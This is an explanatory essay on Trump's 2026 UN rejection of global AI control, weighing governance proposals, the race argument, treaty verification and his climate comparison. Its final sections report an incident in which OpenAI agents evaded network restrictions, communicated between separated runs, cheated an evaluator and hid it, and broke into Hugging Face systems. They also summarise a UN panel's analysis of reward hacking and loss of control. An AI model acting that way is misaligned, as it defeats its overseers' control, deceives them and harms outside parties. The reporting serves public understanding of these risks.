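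The leaders say governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust. Much of this resembles what Amodei had called democratic coordination, but the leaders do not ask for a limit on the speed of progress.

The last demand comes closest to global control. UN members should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. The leaders do not say where those thresholds lie, and they ask governments only to explore the idea. In arms control, "verification" means checking that others are keeping their promises. "Enable" leaves open whether the institution would send its own inspectors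 or only develop methods for others to use.

Both AFP and Roytburg wrote that the leaders had urged "binding" safety measures, a word that does not appear in the leaders' text. It is a defensible summary of a demand for mandatory testing, but it makes the document sound more like a draft treaty than it is. The leaders do not set a deadline, propose penalties, or say what should happen to a company or country that refuses. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He welcomed the calls world leaders were making at the UN, but thought the urgency required practical solutions.

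Besides the United States and China, the countries that did not sign included Britain, France, Japan and India, according to Stanciuc. Not signing did not always mean opposition. France had organised the Security Council's session on AI that week, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. When the UN launched the Global Dialogue in 2025, China strongly supported a global framework and only the United States pushed back, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

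### The law that does reach American companies

Unlike any of these texts, EU law could bind American AI companies in September 2026. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is headquartered.

The makers of the most powerful of these models have the strictest duties. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Its maker must then test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, seven weeks before Trump's speech. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide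 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table sets this law beside the international efforts.

| | Does it bind anyone? | Who enforces it? | Could it apply to the United States without its consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | No | Nobody | No |
| UN scientific panel | No | Nobody | No, though it can assess research on American AI |
| Global Dialogue | No | Nobody | No |
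| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Each state's own authorities | No |
| WAICO | States that join, once the agreement is in force | Official summaries mention no enforcer | No |
| Leaders' call | No | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU, among others | The European Commission and national authorities | Not to the US government, but it does apply to American companies that offer AI in the EU |

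### Does "globalist scheme to control" fit?

Global control is a poor description of the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Both are global, but the panel reports on evidence and the Dialogue is a place to talk. The Council of Europe convention contains binding obligations, but they apply only to states that choose to join, and they mostly concern how governments treat people.

The Trump administration was evidently willing to cooperate with other governments on technology, at least when the aim was to promote it. On 2 September, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that favoured pro-innovation policy and worker training. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) describes the statement as the beginnings of the administration's answer to WAICO.

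The leaders' call fits Trump's phrase best, starting with its title, but "control" has two meanings in it. When the signatories write that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", they mean that people should be able to govern what machines do. Trump presumably wants that too. Only the proposed institution might let foreigners govern what American companies do.

A defender of Trump could fairly say that he rejected "any attempt to construct" a scheme, which does not imply that anyone had finished one. And some leaders clearly wanted more than their joint text asked for. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, describe a club of Western presidents and prime ministers leading a push for "global controls on AI" that echoed the nuclear arms treaties. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had proposed a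 "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The article came out the day after the speech, but the diplomacy it describes had already begun.

The idea also had a history at the UN. In June 2023 Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A UN advisory body considered this in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It did not recommend an agency at that stage, but thought one with powers of verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News article carried by Global Issues, described the participants in the Geneva Dialogue as "wrestling with how to regulate" AI, although the meeting had no regulatory power.

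Outside government, ambitions were more explicit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign that began a year to the day before Trump's speech, called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and warned of the consequences of not having binding rules. The American company Anthropic, and later OpenAI, also called for an international AI watchdog, Gizmodo reports. Somebody who believes that large companies and foreign governments are building a system of control together could find a fair amount of evidence in all this.

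The word "scheme" is harder to defend because in American usage it suggests something underhanded. Støre did recruit Carney by text message and got his answer within ten minutes. But the two men then published an appeal under their names on official websites and invited every other leader to join.

Even a much stronger institution would have needed American consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out some of the most intrusive international inspections, but its inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted. The United States, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, opens civilian sites to them under a voluntary arrangement that excludes its weapons programme. An AI agency on that model could not have entered a laboratory in San Francisco unless Washington had first agreed.

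The AI Act is probably a defender's best evidence. American voters had no say in it, the American government cannot veto it, and many of the companies whose models are large enough to face its strictest duties are American. A company could avoid those duties by staying out of Europe, but it would give up a market of about 450 million people. If it stays, it is often cheaper to build and test one model for everyone than to make a separate European version, so European rules can shape the AI that Americans use.

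Countries routinely apply their laws to foreign companies that do business there, though. American emissions law applied to the cars Volkswagen sold in the United States, and the company paid billions of dollars for cheating on it. The AI Act is also the law of only 27 countries, and the UN had no part in passing it. Trump did not mention the act when he told the General Assembly what he was rejecting.

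## Was the refusal new, and are the reasons for it good?

The refusal was not new. Between February 2025 and February 2026, American officials rejected either a joint statement on AI or international oversight of it at four large meetings, and at two of them they used the words "totally reject". Their arguments are good reasons not to hand AI to a world regulator, but weaker reasons to refuse a verified agreement with China. The argument Trump relied on most, that America must win a race, has the largest gaps.

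### From Paris to New Delhi

Joe Biden's government had supported international texts on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed without a vote. Trump's government changed course three weeks after taking office. At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a defence of the speech, quotes his caveat that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

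The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 countries signed, according to the Associated Press (2025). China signed it and Britain did not. The statement listed shared aims and created no obligations, so the United States was refusing something much weaker than a regulator.

The White House was less dismissive in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. It complained that too many international bodies, including the UN, the G7 and the G20, had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. But it wanted American diplomats to argue inside those bodies for rules that favour innovation, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration also sought worldwide control of advanced chips, urging allies to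 adopt American export controls and proposing tariffs against those that sold what America withheld.

Trump was more open to cooperation in his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025 than he was a year later. He announced that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He hoped that the UN could play "a constructive role", according to the United Nations transcript. He also said that AI might be one of the great things ever but "also can be dangerous".

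The proposal addressed a real weakness, because the convention has no standing system for checking that its members comply. Talks on creating one had stagnated since 2001, when the United States itself refused to support a draft that had taken years to negotiate. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, recounts this history and advises the convention's members to worry less about the details of Trump's idea and to use the political opening.

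A year later, it had produced little. In August 2026 the members' working group on strengthening the treaty was still having trouble getting formal agreement on wording that had been agreed informally, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026). Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026) notes that the treaty still had no independent inspection body in November.

The day after Trump's 2025 speech, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, told a Security Council debate on AI that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to put AI under "centralized control" or to govern it worldwide. In the transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will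 use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said hold back progress.

The two speeches are compatible, because Trump wanted to use AI to enforce a treaty on biological weapons, while Kratsios was refusing a treaty on AI itself. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) took both positions. It called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

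At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios introduced the refusal as something the administration "has now said many times". Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear" and said that governance must be local. He also said that American companies would build AI infrastructure that other countries would own and control, that American agencies would help poorer countries pay for it, and that the US government would start an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents.

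### What Trump added

Trump used the same adverb as Kratsios but rejected more. Kratsios had rejected efforts "by international bodies", while Trump rejected "any attempt", which also covers a group of governments acting outside the UN. Trump also replaced the official phrase "centralized control" with "globalist scheme", which is closer to the language of his older speeches. In 2018, long before he had an AI policy of this kind, he told the General Assembly, "We reject the ideology of globalism."

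Kratsios had twice followed the refusal with an invitation to build on American technology. In the AI passage of his 2026 speech, Trump instead talked about winning and about the character of the people who were worried, and he did not mention the verification system from the year before.

Trump's refusal ruled out more in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because the proposals had changed while the administration's answer barely had. In September 2025 the main proposals before the UN were a panel of experts and a yearly discussion. A year later, the head of an American frontier AI company wanted democracies to seek an understanding with China on how fast AI is developed, and 20 governments wanted to explore an institution that could help verify compliance.

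### Who should decide?

The best argument for refusing is that Americans can vote out a president who handles AI badly, but not the head of an international agency. Many of the governments that would help run such an agency, including China's, do not answer to voters either. National rules are also easier to correct. If one country bans something harmless, its neighbours' experience will show the mistake, but a worldwide ban leaves no other country to compare with. This is roughly what Kratsios means by local governance. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy.

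The argument is strong against an agency that makes rules by majority vote, but weak against a treaty, which cannot bind the United States without its consent. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (Perlo, 2025) reported that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied to Kratsios that regulation remains the business of sovereign states.

Kratsios said in New Delhi that international efforts were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". By that reasoning, a treaty that respects sovereignty would achieve nothing. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a counterexample, because the United States gave up some freedom of action in exchange for something it wanted more, the destruction of Soviet missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket plant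 in Utah for years to check what left it. Ronald Reagan signed the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

Sovereignty can also be an argument for control. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, briefed the Security Council at the same meeting as Kratsios. He warned governments not to cede sovereignty to AI companies or to the models those companies release. A Kenyan voter has no say in what a San Francisco laboratory builds, even though an escaped AI agent could damage a Kenyan bank as easily as an American one.

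### Can national law do the job?

Kratsios prefers rules for particular uses, so medical regulators would handle medical AI and financial regulators would handle financial AI. This is sensible for most harms. An agency that has spent decades judging medical devices is better placed than a UN body to judge a program that reads X-rays. The United States can also rely on its own law more than most countries can, because most frontier AI companies are American.

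But a general-purpose agent that breaks out of a test does not belong to any sector. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were not doing anything that a medical or mortgage regulator oversees. American law also cannot compel a laboratory in Hangzhou to test its models. And the argument works only if national rules exist, so people who make it should want Congress to write some. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI when Trump spoke, and he had just said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president.

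Refusing to take part could also hurt the United States later. If AI causes a disaster, the country may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with it (Axios, 2025).

### Would rules protect the largest companies?

Vance and Kratsios both warned that heavy regulation helps incumbents, the companies that already dominate a market. Testing, paperwork and lawyers cost about the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so they burden small companies most. Developers of open-weight models face a further risk. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator who wants to be able to withdraw dangerous systems may ban open-weight releases entirely.

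The usual answer is to exempt everyone below a certain size. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act start at an amount of computation that a start-up is unlikely to afford. This spares most small companies, but not a large open-weight developer.

This argument is also hard to reconcile with Trump's. In his posts of 14 September, he assumed that regulation could bankrupt the industry leaders who were asking for it. A rule could hardly both ruin the leading companies and shield them from competitors. Nor does leaving AI unregulated keep the market open, because very few newcomers can match what the leading companies spend. Kratsios himself told the New Delhi summit that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

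Kratsios adds that caution can also do harm. He compares AI to nuclear power, which he thinks was "abandoned and left unrealized" because of fear. The loss was real, since air pollution from coal plants that reactors might have replaced has killed a great many people. But much of the fear came from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. International inspection did not stop France from getting most of its electricity from reactors. A large AI accident could turn the public against AI in the same way, which would be a reason to prevent one.

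### The race

Trump's central argument was that "whoever wins" AI wins, so he would not slow America down. The administration had made the same case at greater length in the introduction to the Action Plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments by the think tank's researchers. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, so America must win, as it won the space race.

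This justifies refusing any international limit only if finishing first brings a lasting advantage, the winner stays in control of what it has built, and there is no way to get rivals to slow down at the same time. The last condition matters because a limit that both sides keep would leave America's lead unchanged.

The space race is a poor example of a lasting advantage. Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union remained a military equal for another two decades. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. In an ordinary commercial contest, the second-place company can still do well, and customers may not want one company to win. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS researchers, saw a tension between calling for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on it.

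AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. A laboratory three months ahead might then use its systems to build better ones and be a year ahead within months, with no way for anyone to catch up. A defender of the race argument should rely on this possibility, since without it AI looks much more like those earlier technologies. But recursive self-improvement is also one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. The faster AI improves itself, the less time people have to check what they are building, so the winner is most likely to lose control in the same circumstances that make winning most important.

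The administration had acknowledged in its Action Plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict, and had proposed a military research programme on controlling them. Bengio told the Security Council that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions. Fourteen months after the plan came out, nobody had announced a solution.

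### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

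A team's willingness to take risks depends on how much it minds losing, which the paper calls enmity, or e. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. This means a team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as the disaster.

Suppose that the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety a little improves its chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. With n teams, these two effects balance when

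s = μ / (n × e),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Take μ = 1 and two teams that hate each other completely. Each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and each thinks a rival's victory only half as bad as a disaster, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

More surprisingly, the risk rises when every team knows the others' skill. The leading team then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level becomes its lead divided by e. With two bitter rivals and μ = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because many races are close and the leader in a close race has little room for caution.

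The model weakens Trump's argument in two ways. Enmity makes the teams reckless, and talk of a contest that only one side can win raises enmity. Also, in the version where every team knows how far along the others are, a long lead allows the leader to be careful, but Trump cited America's lead as part of his case for not slowing down.

The model does not prove that real governments will behave like this, because it leaves out treaties and assumes one race with one winner. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety research also makes products work better. Some of its implications could also be awkward for supporters of regulation. Fewer teams means less danger in the model, so rules that kept newcomers out of the market could make the world safer, a result that critics of regulatory capture would dislike. And an inspection system that only showed each side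 how close the other was might do harm, so it would also need to limit what the teams can do.

### Does America lead China "by a lot"?

How much the United States could slow down on its own depends on the size of its lead. Amodei had said that the democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead without falling behind.

Trump's "by a lot" is fair for computing capacity. Kratsios was in New Delhi to sell American chips when he called them "many times more advanced and reliable than alternatives", but there is a real gap.

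It comes largely from manufacturing. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, so its main shortage is of chips. The shortage may ease if Huawei can expand production.

The American lead in the models themselves is shorter. In late 2026 the best Chinese models that anyone could download were some months behind the best American ones. The American laboratories also had stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models may understate their lead.

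A few months' difference does not matter to many customers. As early as July 2025, Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, wrote that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use. Kratsios could reply that a billion people were using the leading American platforms, more than three quarters of them abroad. The Action Plan describes winning as having one's technology in use around the world. By that measure, America is well placed in ready-made services but has serious competition in models that others can download and adapt.

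A few months may still be a long time at the frontier when AI is improving as quickly as Amodei says. But he wanted an extra year or two for safety research, and a lead of a few months would not cover that. Trump is right that the United States could not pause that long alone without expecting China to catch up.

A remark by Kratsios qualifies this. He told the New Delhi summit that when rival countries announce breakthroughs, American companies "recognize the tell-tale signs of American innovation", implying that China copies their work. If so, slowing the American frontier would also slow China, because nobody can copy a model that does not exist yet. This would help only until Chinese laboratories caught up. After that, stopping them would require an agreement.

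### Could anyone check that China complied?

An agreement is worth little if one side can cheat unnoticed. The Soviet Union, for example, helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that calls for an international agreement to stop people from using AI to make such weapons are "disconnected from reality".

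Training a frontier model is harder to hide than growing anthrax. A germ weapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building and use the same equipment as a vaccine factory. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and enough electricity for a city. Satellites can photograph a site of that size, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, but finding out what the computers inside are doing is much harder.

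Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do so in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an early language model. Chips in a data centre would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of the whole training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would then pick some chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the record, and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was true. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret data centre with chips the inspectors had never seen.

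*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent verification methods. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI, because a cheat would have to defeat all six methods at once. But many of the tools had not yet been built, or had not been tested against someone determined to get around them.

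In its Action Plan, the White House proposed using location checks on advanced chips to make sure that none had reached "countries of concern". A treaty could use similar checks. They would work less well on chips that Huawei makes, since Beijing would first have to agree to build them in.

These methods also have a limit that better engineering will not remove. They measure computation, and companies keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. A treaty that caps the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the cap, until the forbidden runs were small enough to hide. Policing the research itself would be even harder, because an idea for improving an AI system doesn't show up in electricity use. So verification might work for some years and then get steadily worse. That could be enough for Amodei, who wants only a year or two.

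A treaty also doesn't have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, thought verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant cheating in time to respond. By that standard, America's advantage in chips makes an agreement safer, because China would have to cheat on an enormous scale to overtake the United States. But if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, the risk grows, since even a small violation could matter within weeks.

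Trump did not mention verification when he rejected control of AI. If he thinks China would cheat undetected, he has a serious argument, and it is supported for now by the fact that verification technology is unfinished. That is a reason to fund the technology and find out what Beijing would accept before ruling out an attempt at control.

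## Does the comparison with climate warnings hold up?

Most of the facts in Trump's comparison are wrong, and they would prove little about AI even if they were right. He treated a deadline for cutting emissions as a date for the end of the world, and most of the people behind that deadline are not involved in the argument about AI. But some people did exaggerate the climate danger, and nobody has shown how likely an AI catastrophe is.

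With its unspoken conclusion added, his argument runs like this:

1. Certain people said that everyone would be dead in 12 years because of global warming.
2. The planet cooled instead, and nobody died.
3. The same people now say that AI will kill everyone.
4. So the warning about AI is false too.

### Where the 12 years came from

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. In October 2018 it published *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, a report on keeping warming to 1.5 °C above late-19th-century temperatures, the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement. The IPCC estimated that people had already warmed the planet by about 1.0 °C, and that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate.

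The famous deadline comes from another finding. Researchers used computer models to look for ways to keep warming at or close to 1.5 °C. In those scenarios, yearly carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. They reach net zero around 2050, meaning people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit.

The cuts have to come early because carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so total emissions matter more than any one year's. The IPCC estimated that the world could emit about 420 billion more tonnes and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, which would use up that allowance in ten years. For an even chance, the allowance was 580 billion tonnes, or about 14 years' worth.

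On the day the report came out in 2018, *The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe", counting to 2030. The year 2030 was a deadline for action, and the IPCC did not expect a sudden disaster when it passed. The report projected that damage would grow with the temperature. Coral reefs, for example, would shrink by 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5 °C and by more than 99 per cent at 2 °C. Borenstein points out that the report also said cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over the following 82 years, which is a terrible number but far fewer than the whole human population.

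Some politicians and activists did overstate the danger. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, said young people felt that "the world is going to end in 12 years" if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said only a fool would have taken this literally. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC that year that, according to science, six billion people would die this century. The IPCC had not said this. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who helped lead the work on the report's first chapter, publicly asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

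So Trump had real exaggerations to mock. But Ocasio-Cortez's version was conditional, and the 12 years don't end until 2030, so even someone who took the slogan literally could not have called it a failed prediction in September 2026.

### Did the planet cool, and did nobody die?

Trump said that global warming had been renamed climate change "because the planet was cooling, not warming". But his own government's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recorded 0.45 °C of warming over the previous 12 years, Borenstein reports. That rate is almost twice the long-term rate of about 0.2 °C per decade that the IPCC gave in 2018. Twelve years is a short period, and a few unusually hot years near the end can exaggerate the trend, but the figure does not suggest cooling.

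The forecast Trump ridiculed has held up well so far. According to Borenstein, studies now project that long-term average warming will pass 1.5 °C within the next few years, which would be near the early end of the IPCC's range.

The story about the name is wrong too. The IPCC has had "climate change" in its title since governments founded it in 1988. In the early 2000s the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to use the phrase because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". The idea of cooling has some basis in the 1970s, when temperatures had been flat for decades and a few scientists expected them to fall. But Thomas Peterson and two colleagues reviewed the research published between 1965 and 1979 and found 44 papers that pointed to warming and seven to cooling.

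"Nobody was dead" is true only in the sense that humanity has not died out. In a 2021 study covering 43 countries, Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues attributed 37 per cent of heat-related deaths in the warm season to human-caused climate change. Walker (2026), in *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*, says that millions of people have died as a direct result of the climate crisis. "Direct" is too strong, because the published estimates that reach the millions depend on models of how many people would have died of heat, hunger and disease in a cooler world.

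Trump kept making such claims after the speech. After climate talks failed in late 2026, he wrote that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) explains that this did not happen. Trump was most likely distorting updated emissions scenarios that other scientists had proposed. Such scenarios describe how much people might emit, so revising them does not overturn the finding that emissions warm the planet.

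### Who are "the same people"?

The IPCC's 2018 report had 91 authors from 40 countries, most of them academics who study the climate, energy or economics. Governments then approved its summary line by line. Trump's first administration took part, although its diplomats said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

The best-known people warning about AI in September 2026 were computer scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard technique for training chatbots, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). None of them wrote the climate report. Steve Bannon, who appeared at an AI safety rally,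 had even urged Trump in 2017 to leave the Paris Agreement.

Trump's claim fits some politicians and officials better, especially António Guterres, who spoke shortly before him in New York. Guterres has warned about both climate change and AI for years, and has exaggerated at least once. In September 2018 he said that unless the world changed course by 2020, it risked missing its chance to avoid "runaway climate change". The IPCC report published a month later did not identify 2020 as a point of no return.

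The institutions are also deliberately alike. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reports that a group of UN experts proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC that year. Someone who distrusts the IPCC may well distrust the AI panel too. But the AI panel has its own members, and governments do not edit its findings. This makes it more independent than the IPCC, though governments can more easily ignore a text they never approved.

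### What would an earlier false alarm show?

Even if Trump were right about the climate and the same people had raised both alarms, his conclusion would not follow, as basic probability theory shows.

Imagine a listener who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technology is dangerous. Then a group issues a warning. If the group is careful, it might warn about 90 per cent of dangerous things and only 10 per cent of harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of those two rates:

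(10 ÷ 90) × (90 ÷ 10) = 1.

Odds of 1 mean that danger is as likely as safety, so the listener should now put the chance at 50 per cent.

If the group instead has a terrible record and warns about 90 per cent of harmless things as well, the ratio becomes 90 ÷ 90, or 1, and the chance of danger stays at 10 per cent. The listener has learned nothing from the warning but still has the original reason for concern. A warning should lower the listener's estimate of the danger only if it comes from people who warn about harmless things more often than about dangerous ones.

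People's bad record therefore justifies ignoring what they say, but not ignoring other evidence. A broken window is evidence of a burglary even if the neighbour who points it out is always predicting burglaries.

Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Every extinction warning that people can look back on has therefore failed, and that would be the case even if the next one were right.

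The AI industry's own record gave Trump a better reason than anything about the climate to ask Amodei for evidence. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In September 2026, however, Amodei could point to an incident that had already happened.

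### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 it found an intruder in part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but did not yet know whose agent system it was.

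Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. DW reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in what it called a tightly controlled environment with limited internet access, and that it described the incident as "unprecedented".

The fullest official account comes from the UN scientific panel, which drew on both companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR. Between May and July, with no person directing the individual steps, agents in OpenAI's training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

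The known harm was limited. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials at Hugging Face, which found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had also entered four accounts on other public services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

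Reports of similar behaviour by models from Anthropic and Meta followed within weeks. The incident shows agents breaking into another company's computers without being told to, though it does not show that AI can take over the world.

### What the UN panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the day before Trump spoke. The brief presents the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way people could lose control of AI.

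In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require three conditions: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

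The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Better engineering can deal with much of that. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it.

This can happen because developers train an agent by scoring its results. The agent may learn to get a high score in a way nobody intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). A more capable agent can find more loopholes and hide its behaviour better. Safeguards designed today might therefore fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

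The panel is much less certain about where this leads. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. It says only that stopping these agents does not prove that people will be able to stop more capable ones, and that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. Borenstein's report for the Associated Press describes the brief as warning of a "slight but real potential" for catastrophe, but the panel gives no estimate that would support "slight".

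The panel reports that some experts find human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely. No reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. The brief makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

Here the comparison with climate science works against the people warning about AI. The IPCC had more than a century of temperature measurements and well-understood physics, and it attached a level of confidence to each main finding. The AI panel had laboratory research and a handful of recent incidents, and it published an unedited draft two months after OpenAI's admission. It has good evidence that agents misbehave, but far less about whether the misbehaviour could grow into a catastrophe. A sceptic could reasonably accept the IPCC's findings and still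 doubt that AI will end humanity.

### The case against expecting catastrophe

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel blamed the machine for the company's mistakes, and that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, a harmful shortcut is the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing the rules weakly. They would rely on established corporate liability, which already gives grounds for action without any disputed claims about extinction. Virginia Dignum, who sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, is not hostile to the UN's work on AI.

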